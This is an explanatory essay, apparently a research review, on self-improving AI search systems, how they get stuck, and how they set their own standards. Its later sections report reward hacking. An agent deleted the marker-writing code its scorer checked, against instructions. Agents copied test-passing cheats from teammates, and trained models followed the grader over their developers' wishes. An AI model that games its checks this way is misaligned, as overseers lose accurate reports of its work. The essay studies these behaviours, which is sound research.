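| Version | SWE-bench sample | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
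| Starting agent makes every edit (no self-improvement) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did very badly, but it is a weak baseline because it built on its latest working agent even when that agent was much worse than the one before, so one bad edit could spoil the rest of the run. The version that always branched from the best agent is a better test of deception, since it could return to its best design at any time and differed from the full system only in never building on worse ones. Comparing the three versions suggests that, on SWE-bench, being able to return to the best agent added about 17 percentage points, and branching from weaker agents added another 10.

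On Polyglot, the second gain was 8 points, or only four of 50 tasks. Three repeats of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gain. That is still a small number of runs to support a general claim about search.

The evidence for self-improvement is similar. When the starting agent made every edit, progress came early and then tapered off. Only 32.5 per cent of the agents it produced on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent of those produced by the full system.

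The improvements transferred unevenly to other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the run, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. After the same switch, the agent developed on Polyglot solved 36.8 per cent, barely more than the starting agent's 35.6. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as signs of general improvement, but the Polyglot result looks more like a design that suited one particular model.

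### Judging a design by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine still favours agents with high scores, and these scores can also mislead the search. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) checked how well such scores predict later progress. For finished runs, they compared the number each system used to rank an agent with the best result any of its descendants achieved. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on a sample of SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none.

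Their own system pools an agent's test results with those of all its descendants, a group called its clade, and ranks the agent by the share of attempted tests the clade has passed. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 60, while agent B passes 24 of 60 and its descendants pass 39 of 60. A scores better on its own, but B's clade passes 52.5 per cent of its tests and A's passes 42 per cent, so the system is more likely to branch from B. With this measure, the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.63. Those figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the comparison on SWE-bench is much closer, at 0.51 against 0.41.

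A new agent has no descendants, so at first the system can judge it only by its own score. An agent that scores badly early on but could lead to better ones may therefore never get the descendants that would show its value. After 800 task evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, only slightly more than the 32 solved by the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine improved more clearly on processor time, using 517 hours against 1,231, because it creates and tests agents in parallel and gives each processor a new job as soon as it finishes one.

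Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's prospects could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that no test affects a later one. Both assumptions are reasonable for coding exercises in a sealed environment that resets after every test, but they would fail for a search whose experiments could do permanent damage.

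Another approach is to let agents learn from other lines of descent. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine base each edit on one failure by one agent, although their archives record many agents attempting the same tasks. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents some of these records, including attempts by agents from other lines. Starting from an agent that solved 50.8 per cent of a 60-task Polyglot sample, their system reached 93.2 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 per cent with the same budget. Without the comparisons across lines, the new system reached only 74.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues caution that limited resources allowed few independent runs.

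These scores also show that the 2025 results are dated. The 2026 starting agent, which uses a newer language model, already scored higher than any agent the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on its own Polyglot sample. The newer model probably accounts for most of the difference, and none of these systems can change its language model.

### Editing the procedure that makes improvements

Coding is a convenient special case for self-improvement because agents are software, so an agent that gets better at fixing software also gets better at editing itself. Getting better at a task like judging research papers doesn't have this effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a diagnosis step that people wrote for coding and that no agent can change.

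Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improvement procedure editable as well. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code. The archive works as before, and the rule for choosing parents is similar.

On Polyglot, hyperagents made gains comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues then gave them two other tasks in the same run: predicting whether AI conferences had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. Each method had five runs of 100 iterations. On unseen papers, the median accuracy of the best hyperagents was 71 per cent. It was zero without self-improvement, when the initial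 meta agent made every edit, and zero without an archive. On the robot task, the full system scored 0.372, compared with 0.213 without self-improvement and 0.116 without an archive.

The starting agent scored zero on papers because the grading program couldn't read the format of its answers. Random guessing would get about half of the decisions right, so much of the rise to 71 per cent came from learning the format, and the gain in judgement was far smaller than 71 points. The comparison is still useful because most of the reduced versions got stuck on a trivial obstacle that the full system overcame. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these jobs by hand reached 59 per cent on papers and 0.348 on the robot task, and neither difference from the full system was statistically significant.

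The robot task also had a local optimum. During the search, the reward functions had to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, the agents had to write new ones that made it raise its body as high as possible. Standing tall works fairly well, but jumping works better. The hyperagents almost always wrote functions that produced jumping, while the hand-adapted system's functions often produced only standing.

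Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ability to improve carries over to a new subject. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 iterations to produce a program that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best programs reached a median accuracy of 63 per cent, compared with zero for the initial meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave 62 per cent and only the task agent 10 per cent, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent's improvement procedure.

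The meta agents built themselves useful tools, including a record of scores and a memory of what had gone wrong. One memory entry recorded that an edit had made the paper reviewer accept 94 per cent of submissions, and the next edit set stricter criteria.

That is good evidence that something general transferred, but the effect may be modest. The mathematics graders also started at zero because of formatting, so having already fixed that problem on papers could explain part of the advantage. When Zhang and colleagues instead let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations, those that started with transferred hyperagents reached 64 per cent and those that started from scratch reached 61 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Transfer seems to have saved time without clearly raising the score the system could reach.

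Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks never changed. They write that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They also counted iterations rather than measuring computing power, and an evolved agent may use more computing per iteration than the agent it replaced.

### What the systems could not change

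Each of these searches ran inside limits that people had set:

| System | What the search could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search in the maze | The networks that steered the robot | The maze and the measure of difference |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' tools, instructions and workflow | The benchmark, the language models, the diagnosis step, and the rules for parents and admission |
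| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agents' own code | The benchmark, the language models, and the rules for which agent to test or branch from |
| Hyperagents | The agents' own code, including the procedure for making improvements | The tests, the language model, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the choice of parent |

Self-improving systems have long relied on outside judgement. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program from around 1980, rewrote its own rules of thumb. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Newer systems mostly automate this work with a benchmark.

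A benchmark is a narrow external value constraint. It defines a good agent as one that passes certain tests, and the agents cannot rewrite it. If a lineage drifts into strange but useless code, its scores fall and the system branches from it less often. The experiments therefore show that an archive helps a system score higher on a benchmark that people chose. They provide little evidence about what a search would find without a benchmark, or with one it had written itself.

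Zhang and colleagues loosened one of the limits in a side experiment. Hyperagents started with a rule that chose parents at random, and they could rewrite it. In every run they reinvented a standard method that balances high scores against neglected options, and in several runs they added code that explored more widely when scores stopped changing. The average test score across the paper and robot tasks was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the editable rule and 0.53 with the rule that people had designed, but none of these differences was significant. The experiment still did not let the hyperagents change the tests, partly to prevent gaming.

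## Do current systems get stuck anyway?

Current systems mostly do get stuck, at least in runs of a few hundred to a few thousand steps. But in autumn 2026 AI systems solved problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades, so getting stuck can't be inevitable.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors use a language model to propose changes and a benchmark to filter them. If such a system stops finding anything new, either part could be the cause. Removing the benchmark and keeping every proposed change is one way to see what the language model does by itself.

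### Three hundred changes without a goal

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) gave a language model a short program that steers an agent around a grid and asked for a changed version. They then asked the model to change each new version in turn, for 300 steps, and kept every valid change whether it made the program better or worse. The programs were written in a toy language with actions such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?".

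Different programs can share a structure. The programs "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard to the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right" both have the form "if (test), (action), otherwise (action)". Gurkan and colleagues call such a form a skeleton, and they counted programs and skeletons separately.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and combined 50 wordings of the request with three starting programs to make 150 chains. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons, so more than 93 per cent of its changes led back to a structure it had already used. The median chain had about ten skeletons. In most chains, new programs and skeletons became rare after the first 50 to 100 steps. One chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between the same two programs.

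A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, reached about 270 programs and 143 skeletons in the same number of steps. Random code is varied but seldom useful, so the comparison shows only that there was plenty left to find in the toy language.

The wording of the request strongly affected the results. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons over 30 repeats, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140, about as many as random mutation. The experiment therefore partly measured how closely the model followed instructions, since a small mutation arguably shouldn't change the structure. But instruction-following can't fully explain the results, because requests with nearly the same meaning led to very different numbers of skeletons, and only a few of the 50 requests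 kept the model exploring.

Some models also explored little when asked to explore. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on reached 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased exploration in both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it. They ran each combination of model and request only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Most of the seven models are small, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026.

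Two further limits affect how far the result generalises. The model received only the latest program, so it had no way to avoid repeating earlier programs, whereas a system with an archive could reject repeats. Gurkan and colleagues also never ran the programs, so they could not detect changes in behaviour that leave the skeleton the same. For example, swapping "left" for "right" does not change the skeleton but may completely change what the agent does.

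A chain that produces no new skeleton in 200 steps might still have left its region if it had run longer. If each step had a 1.5 per cent chance of producing a new skeleton, about one chain in twenty would go 200 steps without one, so a single such chain can't rule out an average wait of only 67 steps. Many such chains are better evidence that the chance is low, but they can't show that it is zero.

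A similar experiment with pictures ran for longer. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes a loop between a model that draws pictures from text and one that describes pictures, with each description used as the next request. The researchers used novelty search to choose 100 very different starting texts, and ran each at seven levels of randomness for 100 rounds. The 700 runs ended in about 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. For example, a text about a prime minister and a peace deal led to a picture of a luxurious red sitting room.

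The count of 12 motifs is uncertain. Hintze and colleagues found more motifs when they applied the same grouping method to each level of randomness separately, which is odd because pooling the runs can't remove any pictures. The loop's task was to copy, so the result shows drift rather than a failed attempt to be original. Still, the images drifted to the same few motifs with all 16 pairs of models they tried.

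A few of the loops ran for 1,000 rounds. Milton, in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, reports that the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to a different motif several hundred rounds later. So at least some of these regions aren't absorbing states, because the loop gets stuck in them but can still leave. The new motif was just as generic as the old one, so running the loop longer didn't make the pictures more original. Hintze and colleagues didn't analyse the long runs systematically, so these runs are weak evidence of how often the jumps happen.

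### New candidates, old principles

Real searches have an evaluator, whose feedback should push the model out of poor regions. *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does. The paper distinguishes a candidate, one concrete solution, from a principle, the design idea that a family of candidates shares. For the battery company, each recipe is a candidate and "use a sulfide" is a principle. The program could propose a new recipe every minute without ever reconsidering sulfides.

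One can picture such a search as first picking a principle p with probability P(p), then picking a candidate that follows it. At an ordinary local optimum, the candidates stop changing. In what Ran and colleagues call principle-level collapse, P(p) has concentrated on a few principles and stopped changing, though the candidates may still vary.

Nobody can observe P(p) directly, so they look at the best candidates found so far and calculate an effective number of principles:

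N = exp(−Σ π(p) ln π(p))

Here π(p) is the share of those candidates that follow principle p, and the sum runs over all the principles. Suppose 49 of 50 candidates are sulfides and one is an oxide. The shares are 0.98 and 0.02, so the sum is 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 = −0.098, and N = exp(0.098) ≈ 1.10. Simply counting the principles would give 2, which hides that the search has nearly stopped trying oxides. With 25 candidates of each kind, N would be exactly 2.

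A small N is not enough for a diagnosis, since a search may settle on one principle because it is the best. Ran and colleagues therefore use three conditions:

- *Room to improve.* The run's best result is well below one that somebody has already achieved. For code, this means it takes at least twice as long to run as an expert's version.
- *Narrowing.* The effective number of principles is small, for example at most three among the 50 best molecules.
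- *Plateau.* The run makes almost no further progress although at least 30 per cent of its budget remains.

A run that meets all three conditions counts as strong support for collapse. One that has room to improve but meets only one of the other two counts as limited support. The searches designed drug-like molecules, sped up programs for graphics chips, and chose a few points in a network whose average tracks the whole network. Of 161 runs, 78.3 per cent gave at least limited support and 55.3 per cent gave strong support.

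In the molecule runs with the four main language models, the effective number of scaffolds (the cores of the molecules) fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. This narrowing was easy to miss because the models kept changing the parts attached to the core, which kept a standard measure of chemical diversity moderate. On average, progress stalled between 23 and 62 per cent of the way through a budget of 5,000 evaluations, depending on the model.

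All 20 of those runs ended below 4.3 on a scale where the best known molecule scores 4.699. That molecule is the best from 100 earlier runs of the same search method, and a single run will nearly always do worse than the best of 100. The gap of 0.4 allows for some of this but perhaps not all, so the low scores may partly reflect luck. This is less of a problem for the evidence from code, where the comparison is with an expert's program. Of 80 runs on four coding tasks, 64 ended with at most two effective principles and code that took at least twice as long as the expert's. In 48 of those 64, progress had also stalled early.

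Narrowing did no harm in two control tasks. In one, all 25 runs produced code more than twice as fast as the expert's, though 24 of them used at most two effective principles. The other used a network small enough for a computer to check every possible answer, and the searches came within about 5 per cent of the optimum on average.

### First impressions and long memories

Ran and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the harmful cases. They compared the first implementation of each new principle in a code search with the best program so far. Principles that started ahead received dozens of further attempts, while those that started far behind often received none. The expert's principle almost always started behind. As in the maze problem, the first steps of the right route score badly. This is a correlation, and some principles surely deserved to be dropped.

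One of the tested systems, PiEvo, keeps an explicit list of principles and revises it when results differ from its predictions. A principle that reliably gives poor results can therefore escape revision, because those results are easy to predict. In one run, progress stalled after about a quarter of the budget, but PiEvo still used 90 per cent of its last 1,000 attempts on molecules with large rings.

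The obvious remedy is to add variety. Ran and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on the molecular task:

| Search | Mean best score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 4.03 |
| More proposals that ignore earlier candidates | 4.05 |
| More randomness in the model's output | 4.09 |
| Searching the web for ideas | 4.11 |
| Two language models proposing together | 4.17 |
| Several models, one of which keeps training during the search | 4.29 |
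| Best known molecule | 4.70 |

Every method of adding variety helped a little on average, but only four of the 65 runs with added variety scored above 4.6. About 74 per cent of the 65 still showed some evidence of collapse, and 54 per cent showed strong evidence. In the original comparison of 40 molecular runs, 90 per cent showed some evidence and 57.5 per cent showed strong evidence (five runs belong to both groups).

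The last method in the table, MCCE, is the most relevant to self-improvement because it retrains one of its own models during the search. On average it kept making progress until it had used 85 per cent of its budget, longer than the ordinary searches, but it finished with an effective number of 1.7 scaffolds, as narrow a range as the rest. Five runs of a method that combines several models can't show how much the retraining contributed. The language models stayed fixed in all the other searches, so those searches can't show whether a system that keeps rewriting itself would become more or less likely to escape when it gets stuck.

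Giving the search a better principle helped only some models. Ran and colleagues gave the models a hint 40 per cent of the way through the budget, describing the idea behind the best known molecules without revealing any of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash's average rose from 4.00 to 4.70, equal to the best known molecule, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did not improve. Qwen3.5 did slightly worse with the hint from the start than without it.

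For code, surprisingly, naming the expert's principle at the start made the final programs about 20 per cent slower on average, while a vague warning that the search might have settled too early made them about 17 per cent faster. A model can adopt a good principle and still fail to write a fast program with it. A vague warning leaves the model free to choose an approach it can implement.

Memory can also keep a search stuck. In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 200 searches of 1,000 steps each. On one task, recovering the equation of an oscillator from data, runs that found no good formula early seldom found one later. They suspect the cause is the record of earlier attempts, which the system includes in each new request. Because most attempts fail, the record fills with failures, and the model proposes similar attempts. Gurkan and colleagues' model repeated itself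 with no memory at all, so a search can get stuck with or without memory.

PACEvolve removes weak ideas from the record and backtracks when progress stalls. It measures each improvement as the share of the remaining gap that it closes, so cutting an error from 10 to 8, with a target of 0, counts as 20 per cent. When a running average of these shares gets too low, the system returns to an earlier state, usually a very early one, and discards everything since. Removing weak ideas improved the average run but didn't rescue the worst ones, because the system never removed its best idea, even when that idea was a local optimum. Backtracking rescued the worst runs but made the best ones somewhat worse.

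Even with every fix, the worst of ten runs had about 3,000 times the error of the best, so luck still mattered a great deal. Yan and colleagues also needed a target score to measure the remaining gap. The target for an equation is zero error, but an open-ended search has no such target and would need another way to detect that it is stuck.

### Real research

Molecules and toy programs are very different from research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a problem in a system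 that evaluates itself.

The two strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were among the six, so greater capability hasn't removed the habit. It may be fading, though. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's scoring rubric in October. In the November results, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent.

A second Epoch test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), comes closer to self-improvement. Models were asked to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains. However, the test used only one human method for comparison, one that had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try would also fall short of it.

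### The problems AI solved in autumn 2026

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. For finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network, the textbook method takes about n³. After failing for decades to lower either exponent, computer scientists adopted the hypotheses that neither can be lowered, and used them to argue that many other problems are hard too.

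Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, before counting overhead. The algorithm is of no use to a company that plans delivery routes, but for theorists it overturned two of the main assumptions of their field.

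An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It wrote 16 million tokens (fragments of words) in the session, with no human input. An evaluator that rewarded only better constructions would probably have scored this as a failure.

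The algorithm modifies a method from 1982, which uses an identity from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other identities, without success. So Claude was also reusing existing ideas, which Epoch counts as a weakness. But reuse is weak evidence that a system is stuck unless one also knows what results it leads to.

In this case it also led people to new results. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) soon followed. By mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had found a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended the result from three numbers to any fixed odd number, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*.

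It was not a single lucky case either. The exponential time hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites two refutations from October, one by OpenAI and one by Claude, and a more elementary refutation from November.

### What was different?

Exact checking is the usual answer, but most of Ran and colleagues' code searches narrowed even though they had exact checks for correctness and speed. A program can also check a proof exactly, line by line. For 3SUM, though, Claude's formal verification came only after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished their paper, so it can't have guided the discovery. The model could still test its own reasoning as it went, which is harder to do with a molecule.

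Scale probably matters more. A program in Gurkan and colleagues' toy language takes perhaps 50 tokens, so a chain of 300 programs is about 15,000 tokens. The session that produced the 3SUM algorithm was roughly a thousand times as long. It was also one continuous investigation, so the model could return to an idea that had started badly. But the model was newer than those in the mutation chains, so nobody can separate the effect of the longer session from the effect of the better model.

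The two kinds of evidence also differ in which runs they include. Gurkan and colleagues and Ran and colleagues report how typical runs went, including the bad ones. The 3SUM paper describes a session that worked and doesn't report how many sessions on other problems failed. If one session in 1,000 produced a breakthrough, a company that ran 5,000 sessions could expect five breakthroughs, even though 99.9 per cent of its sessions would fail.

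Exact checking helps most here, because somebody has to find the five successes. A perfect checker would pass only those, but one that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the failures would also pass about 50 mistakes. In fields where checking takes a year of laboratory work, the company might never find out which results were correct. Running more searches therefore helps a stuck system much more in mathematics than in fields such as battery design or political philosophy.

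People also did much of the work of deciding what was valuable. An employee pointed the model at open problems in cryptography, although the model then switched to a better one. More importantly, theorists had spent decades proving which problems would become easier if 3SUM or shortest paths did, so everyone in the field could see at once that the algorithm mattered. A system exploring a subject without such proofs might make an equally important discovery and have no reason to pursue it.

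## What happens when a system sets or changes its own standards?

A system that could revise its own standards might keep a discovery that its original evaluator would reject. It could also get a perfect score by making the test easier. So far, researchers have documented many more cases of systems making their tests easier than of systems improving their standards.

### What the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the agents pursue

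Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which an open-ended search can have an aim:

- *Ideal objective:* what the designer wants, including things too obvious to write down, such as not hurting anyone.
- *Explicit incentives:* what the search actually rewards.
- *Agent incentives:* what the agents that come out of the search pursue, if they are capable of learning.

A designer with a specific goal may fail to capture it in the reward. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might learn to puncture its bag so it can keep collecting the same dirt forever.

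When a search has no fixed goal, its reward is indirect from the start. The battery company wants an electrolyte it can sell, but its program rewards any material that differs from those in the archive, in the hope that some will be sellable. That reward is a guess about which conditions lead to good discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. Indirect control often goes wrong in ecology. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for.

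Agents can also pursue something other than what the search rewards. Hunger helped people's ancestors survive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation. At the battery company, an agent might learn that contaminated samples give readings unlike anything in the archive, and start contaminating samples. If the company then stopped rewarding odd readings, the agent might keep contaminating them out of habit.

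This second kind of divergence can be good, as human evolution suggests, and Ecoffet and colleagues think designers may sometimes want agents to outgrow the search's incentives. Much work in AI safety tries to keep an agent's goals close to its reward, which makes less sense if the reward was only a rough means to something else. But an agent that stops caring about novelty might start caring about keeping itself switched on rather than about batteries.

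Designers can also reshape agents afterwards. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, although evolution had never selected foxes for tameness. But the breeders could see which foxes were tame, and the foxes had no way to change the criterion.

### When the system marks its own work

Developers have practical reasons to let a system set its own standards. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and that human evaluation cannot keep up with a growing system. Human feedback may also become less informative as models approach their graders' ability.

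Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers partly by who validates the improvements. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, a program produces the score, and people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the papers belong to the second group. Closed loops are rare, and the survey found hardly any that also rewrite their own definition of "better". One person corrected the automatic sorting, so the boundaries between groups are rough. The survey can't cover private work at AI companies, where the most autonomous systems are likely to be.

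A copy of a system is a poor judge of that system's answers because it tends to overlook the same mistakes. If the system gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, an independent judge that accepts every correct answer and misses a tenth of the mistakes will keep 82 answers, of which 2 are wrong. A copy that also accepts every correct answer but misses nine-tenths of the mistakes will keep 98, of which 18 are wrong. The system then trains on answers with an error rate almost as high as before they were judged.

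The judge may even accept mistakes more often than correct answers. Chen and colleagues describe research which found that rewarding models for confidence favours their most confident errors. Suppose the judge accepts every mistake but only 80 per cent of correct answers, and each new generation has the same error rate as the answers accepted from the previous one. The ratio of wrong to right answers then grows by a quarter each round. If 20 per cent of answers are wrong at the start, about 70 per cent are wrong after ten rounds.

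A system that can edit its own evaluator can raise its score without improving. If it solves 40 of 100 tasks, it could learn to solve 10 more and score 50 per cent, or it could delete the 60 it fails and score 100 per cent. Any rule that keeps the higher-scoring version will keep the deletion. The next generation inherits the shorter test, so learning the deleted tasks would not raise its score. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that when a system revises its criteria, higher scores may reflect only a change in what it measures.

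A system can cheat even a fixed evaluator if it controls the evidence. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the task was to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used software tools. The scoring program, which the agents could neither see nor edit, checked their logs for certain markers. After two rounds of changes, one agent went against explicit instructions and removed the code that wrote the markers, which gave it a perfect score without fixing the fault. The best agent that made a real attempt scored 1.67 out of 2, so selecting by score alone would have favoured the agent that cheated. The researchers saw more of this behaviour when agents could read the scoring code.

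Around 1980, EURISKO developed some rules that earned credit by exploiting the system for awarding it, as Cao and Yang (2026) recall in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes more recent experiments with four kinds of flawed scoring, including one in which models evaluated themselves. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

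### How cheating spreads between agents

Many AI agents now work in teams and build on each other's results, so one agent's low standard can become the team's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each session of a model as one agent.

Every agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' previous submissions. An automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Agents cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent for agents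 that saw only honest work.

The first cheats in that experiment arose naturally, so problems that invite cheating could explain some of the difference. Vaid ran further experiments that planted the same cheat and changed one detail at a time. Agents copied the cheat 96 per cent of the time when it was marked as accepted in the file, and 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the decision. Cheating also spread after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, with 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheating anyway.

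Agents that see an accepted cheat might copy it because they take it as permission, or because it shows them how to pass. Vaid found evidence for both. Lone agents with no cheat to copy still cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests. Among team agents that had an empty file and didn't read that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. This difference supports the permission explanation, but some agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that being shown a method matters too.

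A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the system had accepted anything. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if they could see an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent if they could see one that had been accepted. An archive of successful designs is also a record of accepted work, so a self-improving search might spread its evaluator's mistakes in the same way.

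But the effect may depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so no company's models are clearly immune.

It's also unclear how long the habit lasts. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but no agent cheated on the second. The models' weights never changed, so the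 experiments can't show what would happen if an accepted cheat entered a training set.

### Does varied training produce reward-seekers?

Training can make more lasting changes to what a model pursues. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The model could learn the skills each task needs, but it could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking.

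*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, reasoning about reward can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The less likely it is at first, the more varied the training must be.

A much cruder calculation shows why. Suppose a strategy's weight grows by 1 per cent each time it has a chance to earn reward, and training lasts 2,000 episodes. A skill that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 1, and reward-seeking, which works in every environment, starts with a weight of one-millionth. If the episodes are split evenly between two environments, each skill gets 1,000 chances and ends with about 48 times the weight of reward-seeking. If the same 2,000 episodes are split evenly among ten environments, each skill gets only 200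 chances, and reward-seeking ends with about 60 times the weight of any one skill.

The calculation assumes that the general strategy earns as much reward as the specialised skills, which may not be true. The calculation also applies to any general ability. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, for example, works in many environments but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore favour honest reasoning just as easily. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

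Some direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. Apollo Research, which did the work with OpenAI, concluded that such models may act against their developers' intentions when they expect a higher reward for it.

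That experiment measured the effect of more training, but the toy model's prediction is about more varied training, so the prediction has been derived but not tested. If it is right, it matters especially for self-improving systems that invent their own tasks, because they could keep making their training more varied without anyone deciding that they should.

### Why a safety judgement can expire

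A developer could test a system thoroughly before release and then find that the results no longer apply. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an open-ended system has no safety property that one round of testing can settle. They define the risk of a future artifact A, as an observer estimates it at time t, as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm that A does and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. The observer accepts A as safe if R_t(A) is no greater than some threshold ε. The judgement fails to carry over if one artifact meets the threshold and a later one exceeds it.

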